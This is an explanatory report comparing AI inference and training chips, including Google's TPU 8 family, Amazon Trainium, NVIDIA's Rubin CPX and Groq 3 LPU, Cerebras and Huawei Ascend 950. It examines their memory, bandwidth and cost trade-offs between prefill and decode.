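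Both figures compare a new chip with an old one, so they include all improvements between generations. Measuring the benefit of separate training and inference chips would require running the same inference work on TPU 8i and TPU 8t, or comparing TPU 8i with a general-purpose chip of the same generation. As of November 2026, Tom's Hardware had found no third-party results for any eighth-generation TPU.

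### Four systems from two chips

In November 2026 Google added two systems without designing a new chip for either. The Tribune's *Google expands eighth-generation hardware lineup with TPU 8tx and 8i Max* explains that a new chip takes years, but Google can combine existing silicon with different packaging, memory, networks and security features in months.

TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, for agents that work through whole codebases or hours of video. It has about 20.2 petaFLOPS of arithmetic, 768 MB of SRAM and 17.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, each twice that of TPU 8i. Because arithmetic and bandwidth both double, decode becomes limited by arithmetic at the same batch size as on TPU 8i. Customers gain density, since twice as much silicon fits in the same rack space. Google has not published the HBM capacity.

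TPU 8tx uses the training silicon for confidential inference. Data normally has to be decrypted in memory while a processor works on it, so TPU 8tx isolates it in hardware to keep others from reading the data or the model's weights. It is intended for governments and regulated companies, which can also fine-tune models on the same machines. Google replaced the Axion hosts with AMD EPYC processors and the torus with Boardfly.

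Kumari reports Google's claim that TPU 8tx has up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t, with almost no performance penalty (*Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips*). Because both use the same chip, this comparison is the closest thing to a test of what the network contributes, but the hosts also differ and Google doesn't say which latency it means. If the claim holds for complete responses, a good part of what makes a system suitable for inference lies outside the chip. TPU 8tx still has TPU 8t's lower memory bandwidth, so it should remain the weaker choice for decode with large caches.

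### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

ServeTheHome says Google is the only one of the largest cloud operators to design both training and inference chips, while the others design only inference hardware and buy standard chips for training. If so, Microsoft's in-house Maia and Meta's in-house MTIA accelerators are inference lines with no training counterpart. This is weak evidence, because it is a single general remark that names neither chip and is wrong about Amazon. Meta does rely partly on outside hardware. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Meta had agreed to rent TPUs for several years, with an estimated 500,000 to 800,000 chips by 2027 if early tests went well.

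Amazon originally made Inferentia chips for inference and Trainium chips for training, but AWS, its cloud business, now sells Trainium for both. Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* (2025) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that most tokens in Bedrock, the company's service for running models, already came from Trainium. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists Trainium3SR and a preview of Trainium4 but no new Inferentia. The company's newest inference chip is a Trainium, though the brief doesn't prove that Amazon has ended the Inferentia line.

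Trainium3's specifications also look like those of an inference chip. A server of 144 chips reaches 362 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, or about 2.5 petaFLOPS per chip. Each chip has 144 GB of HBM with 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. The table compares Trainium3 with Google's chips at 8 bits, assuming that both new TPUs run at half their 4-bit speed.

| Chip | Offered mainly for | Peak 8-bit arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | HBM per petaFLOPS (GB) | Bandwidth per petaFLOPS (TB/s) |
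|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Both | 4.6 | 42 | 1.6 |
| TPU 8t | Training | 6.3 | 34 | 1.0 |
| TPU 8i | Inference | 5.1 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Trainium3 | Both | 2.5 | 57 | 1.9 |

By this measure, TPU 8t is the unusual chip. TPU 8i has about as much HBM bandwidth relative to its compute as the two general-purpose designs, and it differs from Ironwood mostly in its SRAM, network and unit for collective operations. Google appears to have specialised its HBM mainly by giving the training chip less bandwidth.

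Amazon added several features that help inference to Trainium3, the chip it uses for both training and inference. Trainium3 can store weights in 4 bits while calculating in 8, so it loads them twice as fast. At that setting, arithmetic becomes the limit once about 130 tokens share each reading of the weights, compared with 290 on TPU 8i with 4-bit arithmetic. Trainium3 also has hardware for routing tokens to experts, separate cores for communication, and switches that let any of the 144 chips in a server exchange data with any other.

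Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, shifts the balance towards arithmetic. Hardwareluxx reports that Amazon is targeting ten times Trainium3's 4-bit arithmetic, five times its bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. Trainium4 would therefore have half as much bandwidth and a fifth as much capacity per 4-bit operation as Trainium3. A new compression method partly offsets this by shrinking the KV cache, by about 70% in Amazon's own tests. The shift may also reflect how Amazon divides work between its chips, since it now has Trainium3SR for customers who want the fastest decode.

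## What do chips built for only one phase of inference look like?

An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate machines doesn't need every chip to be good at both. A prefill chip can use slow, cheap memory, and a decode chip doesn't need much computing power. NVIDIA announced one of each within seven months, but it has brought only the decode chip to market.

### Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill

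NVIDIA (2025) announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a GPU for very long prompts, such as whole codebases or an hour of video. It was due at the end of 2026 and would work beside ordinary Rubin GPUs.

NVIDIA advertised 30 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for CPX, a figure that counts multiplications the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Patel, Nishball and Chen put the speed without skipping at 20 petaFLOPS in *Another Giant Leap* (2025). By their figures, CPX has 60% of the arithmetic speed of an ordinary Rubin GPU and 44% of its memory capacity, but only a tenth of its memory bandwidth, at 2 TB/s compared with the 20.5 TB/s planned for Rubin at the time.

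The bandwidth is low because CPX uses GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, instead of HBM. GDDR7 connects to CPX over 512 data lines that each carry 32 gigabits per second. It sits on the circuit board, outside the processor's package, so CPX avoids the expensive packaging that HBM requires. Patel and colleagues estimated that GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. CPX also has less memory than Rubin, so its total memory cost is about a fifth of Rubin's.

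Prefill can work with slow memory because many tokens share each read of the weights. Arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit at about 10,000 FLOP per byte read on CPX, compared with 1,600 on Rubin. With 4-bit weights, reaching that point takes about 2,500 tokens per read on CPX and 400 on Rubin.

Processing a 10,000-token prompt with Llama 3.1 70B takes at least 70 milliseconds of arithmetic on one CPX chip and 42 on one Rubin, excluding attention. Reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds on CPX and 1.7 on Rubin, so even CPX's slower memory finishes long before the arithmetic, and Rubin's expensive HBM would be idle 96% of the time. In decode, CPX's memory would limit a single user to 57 tokens per second, compared with 586 on Rubin.

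CPX is less suited to short prompts, because the server has to combine several of them to reach 2,500 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models require even more, about 80,000 tokens for the experts of DeepSeek-V3. These requirements fit NVIDIA's emphasis on very long prompts, where attention also adds a lot of arithmetic.

CPX also lacks NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, and communicates through ordinary network adapters. Patel and colleagues consider this sufficient if the operator uses pipeline parallelism, which needs little communication. For the 10,000-token Llama prompt, each chip would send 164 MB, which takes 1.6 milliseconds on a 100 GB/s adapter.

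A larger drawback is that an operator can't easily use CPX for anything but prefill. NVIDIA's combined rack had two CPX chips for each Rubin GPU, but the best ratio of prefill to decode GPUs ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 in simulations by Mitra and colleagues. When prompts are short or mostly cached, idle Rubin GPUs can switch to decode, but idle CPX chips would be about ten times slower at it. NVIDIA also planned a separate CPX rack, which would have let customers choose the ratio.

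### Why NVIDIA put decode first

CPX was missing from the keynote at NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2026. Ian Buck, the company's head of data-centre computing, told reporters that NVIDIA had "pulled" CPX to concentrate on a decode chip because it could bring out only a limited number of chips that year (transcribed in Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026).

Buck called CPX "still a good idea" that could lower the cost of prefill, but said ordinary GPUs were enough for now. A faster prefill chip shortens only the wait for the first token, and operators can do the same by adding GPUs, since prefill is easy to divide among them. A faster decode chip speeds up every later token, which is much harder to do by adding GPUs.

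Two other developments weakened the case for CPX, although Buck didn't mention them. Agents reuse most of their prompts from a cache, which leaves less prefill work. NVIDIA lists this caching as one reason decode takes up a growing share of each request. Ordinary DRAM had also become nearly as expensive as HBM by mid-2026. If GDDR7 prices followed the rest of the market, CPX lost part of its cost advantage.

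Patel and colleagues had called CPX a "game changer" and predicted that competitors would have to develop their own prefill chips. StorageReview was more sceptical in *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) and saw little that CPX could do that Rubin couldn't. That describes its abilities fairly, but CPX was meant to do the same work more cheaply, and nobody has been able to test whether it would.

NVIDIA has not formally cancelled Rubin CPX. Buck said the company would think about it more for the next generation, and Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that it may return with the Feynman generation in 2028. According to PC Gamer, the Korean publication The Elec found no orders for CPX circuit boards or memory and wrote that the industry regards the project as effectively cancelled.

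### Groq 3 LPU, a chip for decode

NVIDIA's decode chip, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), came from the start-up Groq. In December 2025, NVIDIA paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its staff. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, write that NVIDIA had no part in designing the chip. It is Groq's third design. The second never reached the market because its links to other chips failed to run at the intended speed.

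Each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, about 1.2 petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, and no HBM. The LPU and CPX each use a single die close to the largest size manufacturers can make, but they divide the area in opposite ways. SRAM fills much of the LPU, leaving only a small part for matrix arithmetic.

The LPU's break-even intensity is

1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (150 × 10¹²) = 8 FLOP per byte.

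With 8-bit weights, the LPU can use all of its arithmetic when four tokens share each weight read. For DeepSeek-V3, a batch of about 130 conversations would give each expert four tokens on average. Rubin, using 4-bit weights, would need about 13,000 conversations to use all of its arithmetic. The LPU can therefore work efficiently with the small batches that make decode fast. Larger batches make tokens cheap on a GPU but bring the LPU little further gain.

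The price is capacity. An LPU can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds because there is so little of it. A rack of 256 LPUs, which NVIDIA calls LPX, holds 128 GB, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights needs 1,000 GB, so

1,000 ÷ 128 = 7.8,

or eight racks with 2,048 LPUs. Four Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 22 racks at 8 bits. Patel and colleagues expect a revised chip, the LP35, to support NVIDIA's NVFP4 format. With its scale factors, this takes 4.5 bits per weight, so the trillion-weight model would need 563 GB, or five racks.

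These figures don't include any KV caches. Llama 3.1 70B fits in one rack at 8 bits, leaving 57 GB, enough for only two KV caches of 128K tokens. Buck acknowledged that LPUs can run a large model on their own and reach 1,000 tokens per second, but said this takes so many chips that it makes no economic sense.

NVIDIA also lists 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory per LPX rack, but the LPUs can't reach it quickly. In the production version that Patel and colleagues describe, each LPU has one 100-gigabit connection to the helper chip that controls this memory. That is 12.5 GB/s, about 12,000 times slower than the LPU's own SRAM. The DDR5 can hold KV caches or a small draft model, but streaming the main model's weights from it would lose the speed that makes an LPU worth using.

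### Scheduling every clock cycle in advance

A GPU schedules much of its work while a program is running, such as which calculation to start next and which data to keep in its fast caches. For an LPU, the compiler, which translates a model into instructions, plans all of this before the program starts, down to the clock cycle.

This is possible because the hardware always takes the same time for the same operation. StorageReview explains that data moves through an LPU one step per clock cycle, so the compiler can calculate exactly where each piece will be ten cycles later. The chip has no automatic caches, so a cache miss can never delay a read.

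The compiler also schedules data transfers between chips. On an ordinary network, a sender may have to request a transfer, wait for confirmation and compete with other messages for the same link. An LPU sends data in the cycle the compiler has scheduled, and the receiving LPU uses the data in the cycle it arrives. The messages don't need an address. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, so the hardware continually corrects for the difference.

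For decode, this reduces the fixed delay that makes small messages slow. NVIDIA says an LPU also saves time by sending results as soon as it has enough to fill a 320-byte block, before the whole matrix multiplication finishes. The next chip can begin working while the first is still calculating.

A fixed schedule is a poor match for work that changes from one token to the next. Attention takes longer as the text grows, and the model chooses different experts for each token, but the feed-forward weights always have the same size and location. Patel and colleagues give this as a reason, in addition to the memory that the caches need, to run attention on GPUs and the feed-forward layers on LPUs.

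### How LPUs and Rubin GPUs share a model

NVIDIA's main design uses the split between attention and feed-forward layers described earlier. A request goes through these steps:

1. Rubin GPUs run prefill and keep the KV cache in their HBM.
2. For each new token, the GPUs calculate attention in the first layer and choose the experts.
3. They send the token's list of numbers to the LPUs that hold those experts.
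4. The LPUs do the feed-forward arithmetic and return the result.
5. The GPUs go on to the next layer, and after the last one the system has its next token.

The LPUs and GPUs work on alternating batches, as in MegaScale-Infer. They don't share a clock schedule, so a programmable chip passes data between them, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

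With this split, moving data between the two kinds of chip may take longer than reading the experts' weights. One DeepSeek-V3 expert has 44 MB of 8-bit weights, so an LPU can hold 11 of them. Even reading all 11 takes only 3.3 microseconds per layer, or about 0.2 milliseconds over the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. The 116 crossings between GPUs and LPUs add about 0.6 milliseconds if each takes 5 microseconds, as assumed earlier. At 1,000 tokens per second, the system has only 1 millisecond per token for everything, including attention, unless it also uses speculative decoding. NVIDIA says the connection reduces latency "to near zero" but doesn't give a figure.

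For the same reason, the rack's advertised SRAM bandwidth of 40 PB/s is a poor guide to the speed of one reply. NVIDIA describes dividing large models by layer, so at any moment a token uses only the LPUs that hold its current layer. The other LPUs can work on other users' tokens.

NVIDIA also describes two other ways to combine the racks. In the first, the GPUs run prefill and hand over the KV cache, then the LPUs do all of decode. This avoids constant transfers between GPUs and LPUs, but the SRAM has to hold the caches as well as the weights. The test NVIDIA published in August ran Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on an LPX system. At 8 bits per weight, the model would fill only a quarter of one rack's SRAM, so the test doesn't show how the hardware would handle a model with trillions of weights.

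In the second, the LPUs run a small draft model for speculative decoding, and the GPUs run the large model to check the draft model's proposals. Each side keeps its own KV cache and only the proposed tokens cross between the racks, so the link carries very little data. The large model never has to fit in SRAM.

In a discussion of models with a trillion weights, Buck told reporters that two LPX racks and one Rubin rack could replace dozens of LPX racks and still deliver 1,000 tokens per second. Two LPX racks hold 256 GB, about a quarter of what such a model needs at 8 bits, so his figure makes more sense as a ratio, such as eight LPX racks with four Rubin racks. He also mentioned ratios of one-to-one and one-to-four in the same answer.

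NVIDIA doesn't expect every customer to need LPUs. Buck said they add nothing for several large markets, including offline work, recommendation systems and ordinary chatbots, and that they are meant for very large models, long contexts and agents that communicate with other agents. ServeTheHome reports, based on NVIDIA's performance curves, that moving more work to LPUs raises the speed for each user but lowers total throughput for the same power. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that a quarter of the data-centre capacity allocated to coding would use Groq chips.

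Besides being fast, the LPU needs no HBM and, because Samsung makes it, uses none of TSMC's scarce production capacity. Patel and colleagues therefore regard LPUs as extra chips that NVIDIA can sell without making fewer GPUs.

NVIDIA announced full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt the system. In December, Buck said the first production racks were shipping, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. He added that the security company CrowdStrike had moved a model to LPX.

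### Cerebras and its partners

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across, into dozens of chips. Cerebras makes a single square chip from almost the whole wafer. This chip can hold far more SRAM than an ordinary chip, and data can travel between its distant parts without leaving the silicon.

Cerebras's specifications for its current chip, the WSE-3, list 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 PB/s. The chip has as much memory as 88 LPUs and as much bandwidth as 140. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a break-even intensity of about 6 FLOP per byte. That speed probably depends on skipping multiplications by zero, as NVIDIA's figure for CPX does, so the true break-even intensity may be lower.

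In 2026, Cerebras agreed to combine its systems with those of three larger companies. Under the agreement with Amazon, Amazon's Trainium chips run prefill and Cerebras's CS-3, the machine built around a WSE-3, runs decode. Avcıoğlu reports that AMD has also announced plans to combine its rack-scale systems with Cerebras chips.

The third partner is NVIDIA. In a joint statement in December, Cerebras and NVIDIA described a system in which GB300 racks run prefill and CS-3 machines run decode. NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates the two, and a Cerebras program on the GPUs sends each KV cache over Ethernet directly into the CS-3's memory. The companies said that Cerebras's cloud would offer the system before the end of 2026, and that installation in customers' own data centres had begun. Their plans for 2027 include Rubin GPUs and two new Cerebras machines, the CS-4 and CS-5.

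Through the partnership, NVIDIA is supporting a competitor to its own LPX. But NVIDIA also sells GPUs for the prefill half of the system, and operators can move those GPUs to other work when demand changes. None of Cerebras's partners needed a special prefill chip, which supports Buck's view that existing hardware is good enough for that phase. Amazon has since presented its own decode chip, Trainium3SR, so it may eventually depend less on Cerebras.

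### Does pairing solve the capacity problem?

Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that chips that rely only on SRAM are insufficient for language models. They named Groq and Cerebras as examples. Such designs were plausible when the two companies started about a decade ago, but models soon outgrew the memory on the chips, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

The new pairings don't contradict this, because they no longer rely on SRAM alone. How well they solve the capacity problem depends on what data the SRAM still has to store.

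When GPUs handle attention, the KV caches no longer take up SRAM. The caches grow with every user and every token, but the feed-forward weights stay the same size. StorageReview points out that the number of LPX racks then depends only on the model, however long the texts become.

Moving attention to GPUs still leaves nearly all the weights in SRAM. StorageReview calculates that the feed-forward layers of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, contain 669 billion weights, or 97.7% of the total. The model needs six LPX racks with or without this move.

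Adding GPUs lets these six racks serve more people. Without GPUs, they would have about 83 GB left for caches, enough for 18 conversations of 128K tokens at 8 bits. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has room for more than 4,000. It can't serve all of them at 1,000 tokens per second, because each GPU can read at most 20.5 GB of its 288 GB in the millisecond available per token. At that speed the rack can serve at most about 320 conversations, and real systems would manage fewer because attention can't use the whole millisecond.

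So pairing can spread the cost of the SRAM over perhaps ten times as many users, but it doesn't reduce the amount of SRAM needed. An operator needs enough customers who will pay for fast responses to keep all six racks busy. For a model four times as large, the minimum would be about four times as high.

Cerebras's pairings with Amazon and NVIDIA help less with capacity. They move only prefill to other chips, so the Cerebras machines still have to hold the weights and the caches during decode. DeepSeek-R1's weights alone would fill 16 wafers at 8 bits, and one 128K-token Llama 3.1 70B cache at 16 bits would take up nearly a whole wafer. Pairing does let the wafers spend all their time on decode.

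NVIDIA's plans also suggest that Ma and Patterson's point still applies. According to Patel and colleagues, Groq's design for a later chip, the LP40, adds DRAM bonded directly onto the processor. The DRAM would be a little slower than SRAM but hold much more, and it resembles the stacked memory that Ma and Patterson recommend for decode.

### Huawei's two versions of one chip

Huawei chose a less extreme design. In September 2025, it announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip that use the same processor die with different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. Both were to have 1 petaFLOPS of compute at 8-bit precision and 2 petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision.

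Huawei developed both kinds of memory itself. The 950PR has 128 GB of HiBL 1.0, which Huawei presented as a cheaper alternative to standard HBM, and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT has 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0 and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth.

The 950PR is based on the same idea as CPX, but its compute and memory bandwidth are much more balanced. At 4-bit precision, its break-even intensity is 1,250 FLOP per byte, which is an eighth of CPX's and close to that of Google's TPU 8i inference chip. An operator could therefore use it for decode when there is little prefill work, though it has 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth.

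Huawei groups training with decode on the 950DT, even though training's arithmetic resembles prefill's. The 950DT has the same peak arithmetic speed as the 950PR, so it is no slower at training, and its faster memory helps with the optimizer and with stored activations. The 950PR is best understood as the cheaper version, for work that needs less bandwidth. Because the two share a die, Huawei also avoids the cost of designing two processors.

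### The chips compared

The table lists peak speeds without the gain from skipping zeros, except for the WSE-3. The Rubin GPU is included for comparison, using the same 2025 figures as above. The Ascend figures come from Huawei's 2025 announcement. "Tokens per read" is the number of tokens that must share each read of the weights before arithmetic limits speed, with weights in the listed format.

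| Chip | Intended phase | Peak arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | Memory capacity | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens per read | Time to read all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin CPX | Prefill | 20 (4-bit) | 128 GB GDDR7 | 2 | 2,500 | 64 ms |
| Ascend 950PR | Prefill | 1 (8-bit) | 128 GB HiBL 1.0 | 1.6 | 310 | 80 ms |
| Rubin GPU | All | 33.3 (4-bit) | 288 GB HBM | 20.5 | 400 | 14 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | Decode and training | 1 (8-bit) | 144 GB HiZQ 2.0 | 4 | 125 | 36 ms |
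| Groq 3 LPU | Decode | 1.2 (8-bit) | 500 MB SRAM | 150 | 4 | 3.3 µs |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Decode, in these pairings | 125 (16-bit, advertised) | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | 6 | 2.1 µs |

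## Do specialised chips beat general-purpose ones on cost?

The most direct evidence on cost comes from a simulation. An outside firm has tested NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, but measured speed, not cost. Most of the chipmakers' own figures compare a new product with an older generation, so they don't isolate the effect of specialising.

### Two simulated chips

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, simulated NVIDIA's H100 to test which hardware each phase of inference needs. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill only 17% slower, and removing half of the processor cores made decode only 22% slower. They then designed a prefill chip with more matrix arithmetic capacity and cheap GDDR7 memory, and a decode chip that keeps the H100's HBM but has about half its arithmetic capacity.

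| | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | 1.92 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Memory | 64 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM | 80 GB HBM |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Estimated cost of die and memory | $493 | $907 | $1,035 |
| Rated power | 596 W | 507 W | 700 W |
| Prefill speed (H100 = 1) | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode speed (H100 = 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

To estimate the savings for a whole cluster, the paper replays requests recorded at Microsoft, at 70 per second, on the older model BLOOM-176B. It looks for the smallest cluster of eight-chip machines that stays within set delay limits. Code completion, with a median of 1,500 prompt tokens and 13 output tokens, needed either 25 H100 machines or 18 specialised prefill machines and 7 specialised decode machines. The specialised cluster cost 41% less, and its rated power was 13% below that of the best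 alternative. Conversations, with a median of 1,020 prompt tokens and 129 output tokens, needed either 23 H100 machines or 8 prefill and 17 decode machines. The specialised cluster cost 19% less, and its rated power was 17% lower.

These costs cover only the die and the memory, not packaging, the maker's profit or the expense of designing two chips instead of one. The savings are about $430 per specialised chip for code completion and $180 for conversations. If the second design added, say, $500 million, the maker would have to build 1.2 million specialised chips for code completion, or 2.8 million for conversations, to recover it.

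The savings also depend heavily on memory prices. Zhang and colleagues assumed $3 per gigabyte for GDDR7 and $9 for HBM, but by mid-2026 ordinary server DRAM cost nearly as much as HBM. If GDDR7 also cost $9, the prefill chip would cost $877, and the savings would shrink from 41% to 14% for code completion and from 19% to 6% for conversations.

The prefill chip also becomes slightly slower than the H100 on prompts above about 12,000 tokens, because parts of attention depend on memory bandwidth and on the vector units that the design cut back. Today's coding agents often send prompts several times that long. Splitting the prompt into chunks could help.

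### Changing the workload after purchase

Zhang and colleagues also ran each cluster on the other's workload, and let machines switch phases. The cluster built for code completion could handle 55 conversation requests per second. It cost 23% less than the H100s needed for that rate, but its rated power was 7% higher. The cluster built for conversations could handle 60 code requests per second and cost 11% less than the equivalent H100s. When they kept the workload and changed the model to Llama 3 70B or DeepSeek-V2, the savings were between 22% and 43%.

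The 25 H100 machines bought for code completion could have served all 70 conversation requests per second, while the specialised cluster managed only 55. Enlarging the specialised cluster in proportion would raise its cost to that of 18.7 H100 machines. The cluster designed for conversations costs the same, so starting with the wrong mix of chips added no cost in this case.

The prefill chip decodes at 80% of the H100's speed for 48% of the H100's cost, so it decodes more per dollar than the decode chip does. This part of the result is better evidence for using cheap memory than for specialising chips.

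The simulated chips are also only mildly specialised. Zhang and colleagues stopped reducing the decode chip's arithmetic capacity when the cuts began to hurt prefill performance too much, and their prefill chip has 61% of the H100's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX has only a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth and would adapt much less well.

### When idle hardware cancels the gain

Suppose an operator needs 100 flexible machines, half for prefill and half for decode. Two specialised pools can do the same work for 30% less, so they cost as much as 70 flexible machines. Then one phase's work grows by a fraction d, and the other's shrinks by the same amount. The flexible fleet can still handle everything. If the specialised machines can't switch phases, the overloaded pool limits the system to 1/(1 + d) of the requests. Relative to the requests it serves, the specialised fleet now costs

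70 × (1 + d),

compared with 100 for the flexible fleet. The table also shows what happens if specialised machines can switch but are slower at the other phase. One sixth of their normal rate is roughly what CPX would achieve in decode, and three quarters is close to the SPAD chips.

| Change in the mix | Idle share of the underused pool, no switching | Cost, no switching | Cost, switching at one sixth of the rate | Cost, switching at three quarters of the rate |
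|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 20% | 33% | 84 | 80 | 72 |
| 50% | 67% | 105 | 95 | 75 |

Without switching, a 20% change uses up almost half of the saving, and a 50% change makes the specialised fleet more expensive than the flexible one. For any initial saving s, the two cost the same when

d = s ÷ (1 − s).

That is 43% for a 30% saving, but only 23% for a 19% saving. Agents can easily cause changes of this size, because even a small drop in their cache hit rate adds a lot of prefill work.

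Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a reserve of general-purpose GPUs beside the specialised chips. In the example, the operator could buy 20 flexible machines and two specialised pools that each do the work of 40. This fleet would cost 76 and could absorb a 20% change in either direction. After a 50% change, it would cost 95. An operator who expects moderate changes may therefore do best with a mix.

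### What the LPX test measured

In August 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested LPX with Gemma 4 31B. NVIDIA reports a median of 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context did not slow LPX down. NVIDIA's announcement rounds these figures to 3,400.

According to Tom's Hardware, the next-fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second, about a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX. But Artificial Analysis sent LPX 50 requests one after another, so it never served more than one user at a time. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* adds that LPX ran on a private, pre-release service, while the competitors' figures came from live services. Those services were also handling other customers' requests, so the fourfold lead is not a like-for-like comparison.

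NVIDIA's account of the test omits the system's cost, its power consumption and the number of users it could serve at this speed. Nobody can calculate the cost per token without knowing the number of users. A single user at 3,431 tokens per second would receive about 12.4 million tokens per hour, so every $100 of hourly running cost would add about $8 per million tokens. Serving ten users at the same speed would reduce that to about 80 cents.

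At Hot Chips, NVIDIA showed 10,996 tokens per second for the same model, but it measured that figure itself. AA-AgentPerf, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, would be more useful to buyers. According to NVIDIA, it counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once, per accelerator and per megawatt, while meeting limits on output speed and time to first token.

Analysts who don't sell the hardware have been cautious about cost. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that LPUs alone are not economical for serving tokens at scale, although customers may pay a large premium for the speed.

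### NVIDIA's 35-fold projection

NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin racks paired with LPX will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its GB200 racks. The projection is for mixture-of-experts models with a trillion weights and 400,000 tokens of context, running at 400 tokens per second per user.

That choice of speed greatly affects the comparison. The GB200's throughput already fell steeply between 100 and 200 tokens per second in the InferenceX runs. At 400, on a very large model, its throughput is probably so low that almost any faster system would have a large advantage. The projection doesn't cover cheap, slow serving, where GPUs are most efficient.

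NVIDIA says on its product page that the performance is projected and subject to change. It also promises a tenfold increase in revenue, assuming customers will pay $45 or $150 per million tokens for the fastest service.

The 35-fold figure combines the effect of the LPUs with the improvement from one generation of GPUs to the next. For the LPUs alone, Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA claimed a gain of three to five times over Rubin GPUs on a model with two trillion weights. ServeTheHome gives a gain of up to five times at the highest speeds per user. The comparison with Rubin GPUs is fairer, but it is NVIDIA's own and doesn't include the cost of the additional racks.

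Estimates of how much Vera Rubin improves on its predecessors without LPX vary widely:

- NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt in the company's own tests with coding agents.
- CoreWeave, which rents out these systems, measured 10 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek-R1 at the same speed per user.
- Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, give 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times per dollar for the same model and systems, based on early samples. They work for SemiAnalysis, which doesn't sell the hardware.
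- Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that NVIDIA put Vera Rubin at 2.5 to 3.7 times the GB300's performance in that benchmark. The new GPU also uses 2,300 watts instead of 1,400, so if these gains are per GPU, the gain per watt is only 1.5 to 2.3 times.

Even the lower estimates are a problem for anyone selling a specialised chip, because a customer who waits for the next general-purpose GPU may get a similar improvement without having to predict the mix of prefill and decode.

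### The case for one flexible chip

The start-up MatX is designing a single chip for pre-training, reinforcement learning, prefill and decode. Sacra's *MatX Unified Training and Inference* sets out the commercial argument. MatX wants to sell to a handful of leading AI developers, who run all of these jobs on shared clusters. If one chip can switch between these jobs, it spends less time idle, the developer has fewer kinds of software to maintain, and purchasing is simpler.

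Reinforcement learning strengthens this argument because it alternates between generating answers and updating the model's weights. If generation takes 80% of each round and the update has to wait for it, a separate pool of training chips would be idle 80% of the time. Developers can reduce the waste by overlapping the two jobs, but then some answers come from slightly outdated weights.

Changes in model design can also make specialised hardware less useful. A company that had bought decode chips with very little arithmetic capacity would have lost some of the chips' advantage when DeepSeek's compressed attention made arithmetic the limit for part of decode.

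*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes results from November 2026 for training, post-training with reinforcement learning, and inference for agents, all on Vera Rubin. The results show that one general-purpose platform can do all these jobs well, but not that it does each of them at the lowest cost.

### The reply from the specialisers

NVIDIA also sells the opposite approach, which divides decode between GPUs and LPUs. It argues that timing matters more for some parts of the work than for others. Prefill and attention process large amounts of data at once, so small delays average out. In fast decode, the feed-forward layers work on very small batches, so even slight irregularities in timing slow down the reply. A flexible chip would need to handle both kinds of work without giving up too much speed or throughput.

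The software objection is weaker when the chips are similar. Zhang and colleagues expect their two designs to run the same software with different settings, because both derive from the same GPU. LPUs are much less like GPUs and need their own compiler, although NVIDIA has added LPU support to CUDA, its standard programming platform.

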